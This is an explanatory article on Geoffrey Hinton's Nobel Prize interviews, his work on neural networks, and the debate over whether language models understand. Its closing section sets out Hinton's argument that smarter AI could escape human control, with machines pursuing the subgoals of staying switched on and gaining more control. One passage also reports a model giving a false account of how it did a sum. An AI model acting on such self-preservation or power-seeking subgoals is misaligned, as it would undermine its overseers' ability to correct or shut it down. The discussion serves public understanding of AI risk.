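# Geoffrey Hinton's official Nobel Prize interviews, October 2024 to 2025

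## The four recordings, how they were made and how they were received

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's artificial intelligence. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics jointly to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University. The Nobel Foundation has since released four recorded conversations with Hinton: a telephone call from the day of the announcement, two interviews from the prize week in Stockholm that December, and a podcast episode from May 2025. In the call and the longer Stockholm interview, he tells stories about his life and argues that chatbots understand what they say, that people may lose control of machines smarter than themselves, and that far more research is needed on keeping such machines under human control.

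Hinton earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and joined the University of Toronto in 1987. He kept working on neural networks through the 1990s, when most scientists had lost interest in them, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for ten years, according to Confino's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm* (2024). He resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has warned about them ever since.

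### What the prize was for

In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the two men for "discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, called nodes. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one node influences another, and what the network learns is stored in these weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by strengthening some connections and weakening others, example after example, until the network's answers improve.

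Hopfield built a network that stores patterns, such as images, and can restore one from an incomplete copy. Hinton took that design further in 1985 with the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terry Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist. Some of its nodes are hidden, which means they receive no data from outside and only process what other nodes pass on, as Science News Explores' *Two AI trailblazers win the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) explains. Each on-off pattern of the nodes has an energy set by the weights, and patterns with lower energy turn up more often. The formula for these probabilities comes from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used it for molecules in a gas. Training changes the weights until patterns like the examples turn up often. A trained machine can sort images and generate new ones of the same kind.

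A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a far larger neural network trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train language models by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its layers to find out which weights to change. Hinton helped to develop that method too, in the 1980s, but it is not the Boltzmann machine's learning rule. The Boltzmann machine, the invention that won him the prize, is not part of a chatbot.

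Some physicists found the award odd. BetaKit's *'AI godfather' Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) quotes Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, who saw a physics prize for computer scientists as a sign that physics is in crisis. She also thought the committee was "terribly behind", since physicists had used neural networks for decades. Hinton, who never claimed to be a physicist, told reporters that he had dropped physics after his first year at university because he could not do the mathematics.

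### The recordings

Adam Smith, chief scientific officer at Nobel Prize Outreach, the Foundation's publishing arm, has telephoned new laureates for their reactions since 2006. The Academy rings first, minutes before it announces a prize, and laureates tell their stories of that moment in *The Nobel Prize call*. Smith calls afterwards, and the Foundation publishes the recording. In a 2021 interview about the job, *All we're trying to do is get a glimpse into this person's life*, Smith describes these calls as "two unprepared people talking to each other" and says that they rarely go into any depth. Hinton had also been asleep shortly before his call, which is another reason for caution in treating his remarks as considered statements of his position.

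On 8 October 2024, Smith asked Hinton for "just a few minutes" of his time. Similar calls to the 2025 laureates lasted from about three minutes to nine and a half. The Foundation published the conversation with a transcript, *First reactions* (2024). A copy of the transcript dated the same day includes verbal stumbles, such as Smith's "Where did, where did the news reach you?" The Foundation later tidied the text, so quotations from the call can differ slightly depending on when they were copied.

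The Stockholm interview dates from 6 December 2024 and runs for 18 minutes and 52 seconds. The Foundation's video channel, Nobel Prize (2025), put it online on 14 March 2025. Its page doesn't name the interviewer. According to the chapter marks, the question about the greatest risks of AI takes up nearly six minutes, the qualities a scientist needs take four, and growing up in a family of famous researchers takes twelve seconds. The written version, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, is full but contains errors, such as "Sinofsky" for Sejnowski.

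Hinton mentions Sejnowski in the interview in connection with the prize money. In the 1980s the two men were so sure that the Boltzmann machine was how the brain works that they expected a Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for it, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. When Hinton offered to split it in 2024, Sejnowski refused, saying the award also covered later work in which he had a smaller part. They decided to use half of Hinton's share to found a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". The other half went to a Canadian organisation that trains people in indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. Hinton says Sejnowski could easily have been the third laureate.

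Four days after that interview, on 10 December, Victoria Dyring of Swedish Television spoke to Hinton at the Nobel banquet. Their interview is short, and the Foundation gives no running time for it. It is easy to confuse with the speech Hinton gave at the same banquet, a prepared warning about AI. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance speech* includes the full text of the speech.

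The podcast, Nobel Prize Conversations' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2025), is the longest of the four recordings at 39 minutes. Smith hosts it, and it came out on 14 May 2025. According to the Foundation's description, the two men discuss Hinton's childhood, the pressure of a family of successful scientists, his fascination with the brain, the development of AI, how people can best work with it, and his fears about where it is going. The description opens with Hinton's remark that to remember is "making up a story that sounds plausible to us". The Foundation also introduces him there as a physicist. The episode's page has only this description and no transcript, although the Foundation has published one for a later episode, Nobel Prize Conversations' *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*.

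### The call of 8 October

Hinton knew who Smith was. He said he had noticed long ago that the Nobel website has somebody who calls people for their reactions. Smith congratulated him and asked where he was when he heard the news. Hinton said he was in a cheap hotel in California with no internet connection and a poor telephone line. He had planned to have an MRI scan that day and supposed he would have to cancel it. He had not known that anyone had nominated him, and he was "extremely surprised".

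Smith suggested that an isolated hotel was quite a sensible place to collect one's thoughts. Hinton pointed out that it was two o'clock in the morning, then corrected himself and said it was probably three by now. Asked for his first thoughts, he said he had wondered how he could be sure it "wasn't a spoof call". He was persuaded because the call came from Sweden and several speakers had strong Swedish accents. Smith agreed that a group of impersonators was unlikely.

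Smith then asked Hinton whether he was a computer scientist or a physicist trying to understand biology. Hinton replied that he "doesn't really know what field he's in". He said he was trying to find out how brains work and had helped create a surprisingly good technology along the way. They next discussed the threat of losing control of AI, what governments might do, and whether language models understand language. At the end, Smith mentioned the hotel room again and the loneliness of hearing such news with nobody to hug. Hinton replied that his partner was with him and was "quite excited".

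Two months later, in the Stockholm interview, he retold the beginning of the story in more detail. His phone lay face down on the bedside table with the sound off. He happened to be sleeping on his side, facing it, and saw a slit of light as it began to vibrate. Almost everyone he knew lived on the East Coast, and he did not recognise the country code. This time he explained why he had suspected a prank: "I don't do physics."

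Other well-known phrases from that day come from other occasions. Speaking by telephone at the Academy's announcement, Hinton said he was "flabbergasted", and he repeated it to reporters later. "Still slightly in shock" comes from a University of Toronto press conference that evening. He mentioned the hotel and the MRI scan both in the call and to the press, so it is hard to tell from a quotation alone where a reporter got it. Accounts also differ on when the phone rang. Hinton told the Canadian broadcaster CP24 that it buzzed at one in the morning, according to blogTO's *University of Toronto professor woke up confused at 1 a.m.* (2024), but the summary in the podcast feed, Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024), puts it at around two.

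### A million to one that he was dreaming

The accents did not completely convince Hinton. He says in the Stockholm interview that he suspected for a couple of days that he was dreaming, and that he did "a bit of statistical reasoning" about it. He put the chance that a psychologist trying to understand the brain would win the Nobel Prize in Physics at one in two million, which he calls generous, and the chance that he would win it in his own dream at one in two. The second chance is a million times the first, so by this reasoning it was a million times more likely that he was dreaming.

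It is a joke, and it rests on a real and common mistake. Both of Hinton's figures are likelihoods: they state how probable the news is *if* he is awake and how probable it is *if* he is dreaming. What he wants is the reverse, how probable it is that he is dreaming, given the news. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning the one into the other, needs a further number:

odds of dreaming after the news = odds of dreaming before the news × 1,000,000

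The million is only the second factor. Hinton's conclusion follows if the first factor equals one, meaning that before the phone lit up he was as likely to be in a dream of this kind as to be awake. One in two would be absurd as the share of all his dreams in which a Swedish academy rings about physics. It makes sense only for dreams that bring the dreamer wonderful news, which are rare, and rarer still if they have to last two days and include press conferences. Suppose he spends one moment in such a dream for every hundred million awake. The odds of dreaming against being awake are then a million to a hundred million, so it is a hundred to one that he really won. The hundred million is as invented as Hinton's own numbers, but the break-even point is not. Dreaming is the more likely explanation only if he spends more than one moment in such dreams for every million awake.

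He then said that in dreams of flying, one can remember having dreamt of flying before, and having been wrong, and still be certain that this time it is real. If dreamers feel as sure as people who are awake, feeling sure is no evidence either way. So he waited to see whether he would wake up, and said, "I haven't woken up yet."

### What the press and campaigners made of it

On 8 October, reporters took Hinton's views on AI mostly from the press conferences. *AI pioneers John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton win 2024 Nobel Prize* (Niemann, Borenstein and Corder, 2024), an Associated Press report, drew on the Academy's open call with journalists, in which Hinton compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, expected it to be "wonderful in many respects", and worried about "these things getting out of control". He also said that he puts almost any question to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and finds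 it "a not very good expert". The Jersey Evening Post put the warning before the award in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI's growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (2024). Griffin (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to 'godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton*, recalled in the headline that he had said AI could wipe out humanity. BetaKit attended the University of Toronto's event, where Hinton said he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

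The call itself is less evident in the press coverage. A Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CKOM includes the "spoof" and the "strong Swedish accent" in almost the words Hinton used to Smith. None of these reports discussed what he told Smith about language models and understanding. Confino discussed that view in *Fortune* two days later, but relied on what Hinton had said before the prize.

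The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, quickly used the award in its campaign for limits on advanced AI. In *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, published on 10 October, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, congratulated both winners and added that "just as importantly" they had warned about AI. He noted that Hopfield had signed the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and that Hinton had left Google two months later. He then demanded "meaningful accountability and oversight".

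That is more than the Academy had said. The citation is about machine learning and contains nothing on risk. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, did say at the announcement that the rapid development of AI had "raised concerns about our future", and Hinton told BetaKit that the committee had recognised his advocacy for safety as well. Moons's remark gives his claim a little support, but it falls well short of showing that the prize was for warning people.

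### Whether the prize made him more credible

In its own summary of the call, the Foundation made a similar shift, describing Hinton's "hopes that the award might make people take the fears he voices more seriously". In the transcript, Smith suggests that Hinton's fear comes partly from thinking that language models are closer to understanding than many people allow, then asks whether the prize will make a difference. Hinton hopes it will make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". When Smith asks whether he worries that people do not take him seriously, Hinton complains about linguists. So the word "seriously" was Smith's, and the doubters Hinton had in mind were people who deny that the models understand anything. The summary has some basis, because Smith had linked understanding to fear in his question. But Hinton had asked people to believe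 only that the models understand, which a person can accept without expecting them to take over.

By December, Hinton was saying that the prize "will be useful when I talk about AI risks" because people would take him more seriously (University of Toronto Mississauga, *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*, 2024). The summary had attributed the same view to him in October.

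The evidence that they did is thin. CKOM's story predicted on the first day that the win would lend his warnings credibility, but this was only a guess, though a reasonable one. Two months later, the University of Toronto Mississauga article described how famous he had become. Strangers asked him for selfies, a flight attendant announced his presence over the intercom, and he received many interview requests. Nobody in these accounts reports having changed their mind. His fame had also been growing since he left Google, along with public interest in chatbots, so the prize explains only part of the attention.

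Hinton's physics prize is good evidence that his early research mattered, and it gives some reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about what machines nobody has built yet will do, and a linguist who thinks he is wrong about language has no reason to defer to him because he won a prize for the Boltzmann machine. The prize more clearly gave him access. Before he left for Stockholm, he was invited to join Nobel Peace Prize laureates in a webinar on whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which he thought was a bad idea.

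## Hinton's route to neural networks, and whether language models understand

In the Stockholm interview, Hinton says he had a high school friend who was "always much cleverer than me". One day in about 1965, when the boys were 16 or 17, this friend came in talking about holograms, which were new, and about the psychologist Karl Lashley's idea that the brain spreads each memory over many neurons in the same way. Hinton has been thinking about how the brain works ever since.

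He explained the attraction more fully in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a radio interview from 2023. Every part of a hologram holds the whole image, so cutting it in half only makes the picture fuzzier. Lashley had removed pieces of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered how to do things. Hinton added that brain cells keep dying, yet people don't lose one memory per cell. These facts fit poorly with the usual comparison of memory to a filing cabinet with a separate file for each event.

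### From carpentry to Edinburgh

Hinton took a while to find anyone who could tell him more about the brain. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he recalls studying physiology at university and looking forward to the last term, when the lecturers would explain how the central nervous system works. They explained only how a signal travels along a nerve fibre. He switched to philosophy, which he found "even less useful", then to psychology, which he found "completely hopeless", and then became a carpenter. After about nine months he met a carpenter so much better than he was that academic life looked easier.

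His quarrel with the linguist Noam Chomsky also began around then. Chomsky holds that children are born with much of the structure of language in their minds. In a June 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said that before going there he had worked as an assistant on a project that tested this idea on three- to five-year-olds. The children wore small radio microphones at home, and the researchers collected a sixth of a million utterances, but nobody knew how to analyse them. Hinton thought Chomsky's theory was rubbish, and planned a thesis on a system called LUDWIG, short for Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar.

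He arrived in Edinburgh in 1972, a bad time for such a plan. AI then meant symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts as expressions in a tidied-up language and the machine applies rules of logic to them. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but was just giving them up for symbolic AI, partly because of a program by Terry Winograd that could follow typed instructions about coloured blocks. Many of their meetings were shouting matches. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he had no results in six months, but then kept needing another six.

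The other students told Hinton that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved neural networks to be nonsense. Their 1969 book had proved a narrower result, that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot work out some simple things, such as whether two inputs are the same. Critics also assumed that a network that improves its weights in small steps would get stuck at a poor solution that no small step could improve. Hinton complains that for years nobody checked. Large networks turned out to find very good solutions in this way, though seldom the best.

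### Continental drift

When he was about nine, Hinton heard a radio programme with his father about whether the continents move. Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, had argued that they do. South America fits into "the armpit of Africa", soils and fossils match across the Atlantic, glaciers left scratches in the tropics, and there is coal in the Arctic. Most geologists dismissed this evidence and kept the theory out of textbooks. Hinton says in the Stockholm interview that this is the closest parallel he knows to the treatment of neural networks. The brain was plain evidence that such networks can learn complicated things. Most AI researchers still insisted that knowledge must be innate or come from symbolic rules, and journals rejected work on neural networks.

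He also credits his schooling. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he was sure that everyone around him was wrong about God, and he says "it turns out I was right". His evidence is that he later met other people who didn't believe either, which doesn't prove he was right.

The comparison with Wegener is good but too favourable to the rebels. Wegener, who first published the theory in 1912, could not name a force able to push continents through the ocean floor, and the forces he suggested were far too weak. Geologists had a real objection, and they came round in the 1960s after surveys of the sea bed showed new crust forming along mid-ocean ridges. Similarly, a sceptic in 1990 who looked only at what neural networks could do had reason to doubt them. Hinton told Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that the networks of the 1980s could read postcodes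 and the amounts on cheques but could not recognise a bird in a photograph, because they needed about a million times more data and computing power. That explanation would have sounded like an excuse at the time.

Hinton draws a rule from this for young researchers: if an idea seems right to you and everyone else disagrees, "don't give up on it until you've figured out why it's wrong". He had offered the same advice on the day of the award, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*. He grants that most ideas of this kind are wrong. But his examples are all ideas that succeeded, and people who held out for a theory that never did could have followed the rule just as faithfully. It is also unclear when someone following the rule should stop. Hinton didn't know for decades why his networks fell short, so under the rule he should have continued, even if they were never going to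 work. He adds that one should "just ignore what other people say", but listening to other people is often the quickest way to find out why an idea is wrong.

A better defence of stubbornness comes from Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI and Hinton's colleague at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. Hinton told Edinburgh that Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but wasn't certain, and thought it good that the department had one person working on them. A field can tolerate many people who are probably wrong if one of them may be right about something important. This is a reason for a university to employ someone like Hinton, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to believe his next claim.

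### The pact with Sejnowski

Hinton's own career holds a case in which the same confidence misled him. He and Terry Sejnowski were convinced in the 1980s that the Boltzmann machine must be how the brain works. What persuaded them was the learning rule. The network runs in two conditions, once with training examples fixing the states of its visible units and once freely, and each weight then changes like this:

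change in weight = a small constant × (how often the two units are on together with examples − how often they are on together without)

Learning stops when the two frequencies match for every connection. The rule is appealing because it adjusts each connection using only information about the two units it joins, which could plausibly be available at a real synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Backpropagation, by contrast, sends errors back through the whole network.

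Hinton was so sure of the Boltzmann machine that he withdrew as an author of a set of books on neural networks shortly before publication, because they were mainly about backpropagation, which he thought was "a silly idea". "That was a mistake," he says in the Stanford podcast. He told Edinburgh that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well". Sejnowski's employer, the Salk Institute (2026), still calls his and Hinton's algorithm the most biologically plausible one for artificial neural networks, though that doesn't mean it has been found in a brain.

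The pact to share a Nobel Prize dates from 1983, according to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025). NeurIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks, gives out the $10,000 award that Hinton funded when Sejnowski refused his half. Hinton described a prize for young people with crazy theories, but the rules have since changed. In December 2024, the Canadian radio station CJME reported that it would go to teams of two or more researchers under 40 with a novel theory of how the brain works. By the first award, in 2025, the prize was for a paper from the past ten years that had already influenced the field, and the announcement mentions no age limit.

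Timothy Lillicrap, Daniel Cownden, Douglas Tweed and Colin Akerman won it for a 2016 paper on the weakness of backpropagation as a theory of the brain. Backpropagation sends errors backwards using the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses work in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, and nobody knows how it could keep the two sets equal. Lillicrap and colleagues gave the backward path fixed random weights instead. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones, which made the error signals useful. The committee called this the first concrete, biologically grounded solution to the problem. Hinton sat on that committee, yet he told Mounk that no theory of how the brain gets its error signals works really well. The two judgments are compatible because the paper removes one obstacle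 among several.

### What Hinton means by understanding

In the call, Hinton told Smith that language models "really do understand what they're saying". He named Chomsky's school of linguistics as his opponents, and said they were wrong because neural networks are now much better at processing language than anything the school has produced. He gave no further argument in the call, and in Stockholm he added only that some scientists still call what the models do "just a statistical trick" despite the evidence.

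The Nobel interviews don't explain the mechanism, but Hinton has described it in other talks and interviews. A language model turns each word into a large set of active features. For "cat", he told Mounk, these might include being animate, hairy, domestic and about the size of a breadbox. "Dog" shares many of them, so the network can treat the two words as similar. On this view, words are only pointers to patterns of activity, and the thinking happens in the patterns.

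Hinton traces this to a tiny model he built in 1985, which he described in June 2025 in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The two theories of meaning at the time were that a word's meaning is a set of features and that it lies in how the word relates to other words. His model combined them. It learned statements about two family trees, written as short strings such as a person, a relationship and a second person. It converted the first two terms into features, let the features interact, and predicted the last term. It then used the error in its prediction to adjust both the features and their interactions. Without being given any features, it learned sensible ones, such as a person's generation. It stored no sentences, but it could complete some that it hadn't been trained on.

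Today's models do this with far more features and many layers. The layers matter because most words are ambiguous. In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, Hinton compared words to soft Lego blocks that change shape to fit their neighbours, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026). His example was "She scrummed him with the frying pan". People can guess roughly what she did even though they don't know the verb.

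Hinton's main argument that language models understand is based on prediction. A table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and". But if the text is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that doesn't understand the question will predict badly. So training networks to predict really well, he told Mounk, "forces them to understand what's being said". This refutes the idea that prediction must be shallow, but it doesn't show how much any actual model understands. A model could understand some things and rely on shortcuts for the rest, and only experiments can show which.

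### Chomsky's case

Chomsky and two colleagues, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull, set out the opposite view in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an essay in the *New York Times*. They accept that language models are useful for some tasks but object that the models explain nothing. A child acquires a grammar from a small amount of speech, and human languages share peculiar limits. No known language, for instance, forms a question by reversing the order of the words. Chomsky and his colleagues argue that a theory of language should explain these facts, and that a system can't explain them, however fluent it is, if it could learn a language that breaks these limits as easily as a real one.

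Hinton's remark to Smith misses this. Chomsky's school set out to explain what children bring to language, and a chatbot doesn't provide a better explanation merely by talking well. Hinton makes a stronger argument to Mounk when he says that the models start "with no innate knowledge of language" and end up knowing grammar extremely well. That is strong evidence against the view that grammar can't be learned from examples at all. It is weaker evidence against the claim that *children* couldn't learn it that way, because the largest models train on trillions of words and a child hears perhaps a hundred million by early adolescence.

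Hinton was ruder about Chomsky in Hobart. According to the summary, he compared Chomsky to a cult leader, and his linguistics to studying cars by marvelling that none has five wheels, without ever asking why pressing the accelerator makes them go. He has a fair point, since Chomsky's work covers syntax much more than meaning.

He is less fair to his other critics. He told Mounk that people who call language models "stochastic parrots" are typically linguists influenced by Chomsky. But Emily Bender, who coined the phrase with Timnit Gebru and others in 2021, works in a rival tradition of grammar. Her objection has nothing to do with whether language is innate, so refuting Chomsky does not answer it. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, so a system trained on text alone cannot learn it.

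### Performance, mechanism and understanding

Hinton was right about how well the models perform, which is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. He told Mounk that mathematics is a "closed world", in which a system can make conjectures, try to prove them and so produce its own training data. The major theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 establish that they can do original mathematics of the highest order, but a proof can be valid even if its author doesn't work like a human mathematician or understand anything.

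It is harder to tell whether the models work as people do. Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim directly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered about 100 million words of English according to rules that no human language follows. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words. In a subtler one they put the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, so that a learner would have to count. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch on each version. It learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible languages, which suggests that such networks have some bias toward human-like languages.

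The result has not held up well. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2025) applied the same method to more languages and more kinds of corruption. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily, and no measure tested cleanly separated the possible languages from the impossible ones. On this point, for this model, the evidence favors Chomsky. GPT-2 is tiny and old, and a larger network might show a preference for possible languages, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

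In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, a talk from late 2024, Hinton argued that language models understand sentences in the same way as we do, because they are the best account available of how a person understands one. This doesn't follow, because the best available theory can be useful and still wrong in many ways. Hinton himself made a similar point in a 2022 interview with GV, an investment firm, when he defended simple models of the brain by comparing them to Bohr's model of the atom, which was very useful despite being wrong in a huge number of ways. 3:16 AM's *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* goes further in its criticism, with a flat "No" to the question of whether such systems teach us anything about human language and intelligence.

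Hinton is more cautious in what he says about learning than about understanding. He told Mounk that it is "a huge open question" how similar the brain's way of learning is to a language model's. The largest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples to learn from. A person has a hundred trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, so a brain has many connections and little experience. Backpropagation is good at squeezing a lot of experience into few connections, which is a different problem from the one a child faces.

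Whether language models understand depends largely on the definition of understanding. According to the Hobart summary, Hinton says that understanding a sentence means finding "mutually compatible feature vectors" for its words, or sets of features that fit together. A language model does this by design, so by his definition it understands. By Bender's definition, a model trained only on text does not, and no experiment could change either conclusion. Hinton does have a reasonable complaint about shifting standards. In the 1970s, he told Edinburgh, AI researchers accepted a simulated robot's ability to pick up the right block when told to as proof of understanding. Now that neural networks pass far harder tests, some people say it is only correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding".

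A test of behaviour is more useful, provided it asks for more than fluent answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94 per cent of the time, but models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example of it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that it did not rhyme. A person who can define a concept that well can nearly always use it, so exams can test people's understanding by asking for definitions. All seven models are now well out of date and the failure rates will be too, but exams designed for people may still overstate what a model understands.

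*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is the kind of process Hinton describes, and a table of phrases could not do it. The study also found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other calculating the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

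So the evidence supports the more modest half of Hinton's claim. The models build internal representations of what a text is about and use them to answer, and it seems perverse to refuse to call any of that "understanding". The claim that they understand "in the same way as we do" is much less secure. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, makes the odd objection that people often rely on shallow, autocomplete-like thinking themselves. The blogger suggests that Hinton may be so habitually focused that he doesn't recognise this, and so credits chatbots with something they aren't doing. If that is right, a machine could work quite like a person and still not be understanding much at the time.

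### Remembering as making things up

The school friend's hologram comes up again in the May 2025 podcast. In the Nobel Prize Conversations description, Hinton says that remembering is "just making up a story that sounds plausible to us". This follows from his view of the brain. If memories are not stored as separate files, a person who remembers an event has to rebuild it from connection strengths that later experience has also altered.

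Psychologists have held a version of this since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story and found that they gradually turned its strange parts into familiar ones. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later they asked whether there had been broken glass. There had been none, but 32 per cent of the "smashed" group remembered some, against 14 per cent of the "hit" group. About two thirds of the "smashed" group still remembered correctly, so "just making up" is too strong a description of how people rebuild the past, which is partly constrained by what happened.

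Hinton connects this to the errors of chatbots. He prefers to call them confabulations, the psychologists' word for false memories that a person sincerely believes, and says in remarks quoted in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that "they are exactly what people do". His usual example, according to the Hobart summary, is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about Watergate under oath without knowing that there were tapes. According to the summary, Dean described meetings that never happened. But when the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes in *John Dean's Memory* (1981), he found that Dean was badly wrong about what people had said in a real meeting with President Nixon, though right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon was part of it.

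Gary Marcus, the psychologist and critic of neural networks who wrote *Deconstructing*, replies that human errors are very different from a chatbot's. A chatbot once said that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he says he has never met a person who would make that up except as a joke. Hinton retorts that Marcus is himself confabulating when he says that networks paste together text from the web, since they store only weights. Networks do store only weights, but weights can hold text well enough to reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word.

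Dean's case suggests a limit to the comparison. He had been in the room, and what he got right came from being there. A chatbot that invents a chicken isn't drawing on any such event, so calling both confabulation is better at describing how the errors sound than at explaining how they arise.

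## Whether people can keep control of machines smarter than they are

A machine could understand every word people say to it and still do only what they ask. So Hinton needs a separate argument for his fear that people will lose control of AI. He gives it in the Stockholm interview, when asked about the greatest risks, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are making machines more intelligent than themselves, and will succeed unless "we blow ourselves up" first.
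2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example Hinton knows is a baby controlling its mother.
3. Building the machines does not guarantee control over them, because a neural network extracts its structure from data and nobody knows exactly how the result will work.
4. So nobody knows what will happen. Anybody who is sure that it will all be fine is "crazy", and so is anybody who is sure that the machines will take over.
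5. People should therefore do a lot of basic research now on whether they can stay in control.

In the call two months earlier, Hinton had compared the problem with climate change. He said everybody knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing. He had no "simple recipe" for AI. He called the present "a kind of bifurcation point in history" because people have only the next few years to find out whether they can deal with the threat.

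The fifth step is the easiest to accept, because research is worth paying for even if a takeover is unlikely, as long as the loss would be permanent and the research might prevent it. The fourth step is weaker than it sounds. It rules out only complete certainty, so how worried to be depends on the first three steps. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in a thousand isn't crazy by Hinton's standard, and might reasonably want to spend the money on something else.

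### Whether the machines are coming

Hinton says that leading researchers disagree about when machines will become smarter than people, but that there is "very little disagreement" that they will. The largest survey of the field mostly supports this. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

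The survey also shows how loosely people hold these views. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date moved 69 years later, to 2116. A change of wording shouldn't make that much difference. People also disagree about the route. In a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of 2026, which make the later dates harder to believe.

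### Whether the less intelligent can be in charge

Hinton was still making the point of the second step in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he compared people supervising a much smarter system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

There are more exceptions than Hinton allows. A single-celled parasite, *Toxoplasma*, can make an infected rat lose its fear of cats. Politicians and managers direct people smarter than they are, although the gap is small and laws and salaries help them. A bigger problem with his argument is that no animal has designed a more intelligent one, so nature may be a poor guide to what designers can do.

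The third step is meant to deal with this, and partly does. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and they can copy a network, test it thousands of times and throw it away, which no parent can do with a child. That gives them a good deal of influence but doesn't guarantee control.

### Why a machine would want control

Hinton does not say in either the call or the Stockholm interview why a smarter machine would *want* to take over. This is a large gap, because a superintelligence with no reason to take over might answer questions forever.

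Elsewhere, Hinton uses the idea of subgoals, which are goals a machine derives from the task it has been given. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he gives the example of a machine that has to get from Britain to North America and so derives the goal of getting to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task, such as staying switched on, because a machine can't achieve anything once it is off, and gaining power, because that lets it achieve more. CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (Egan, 2025) reports that Hinton named these two subgoals, as staying alive and getting more control.

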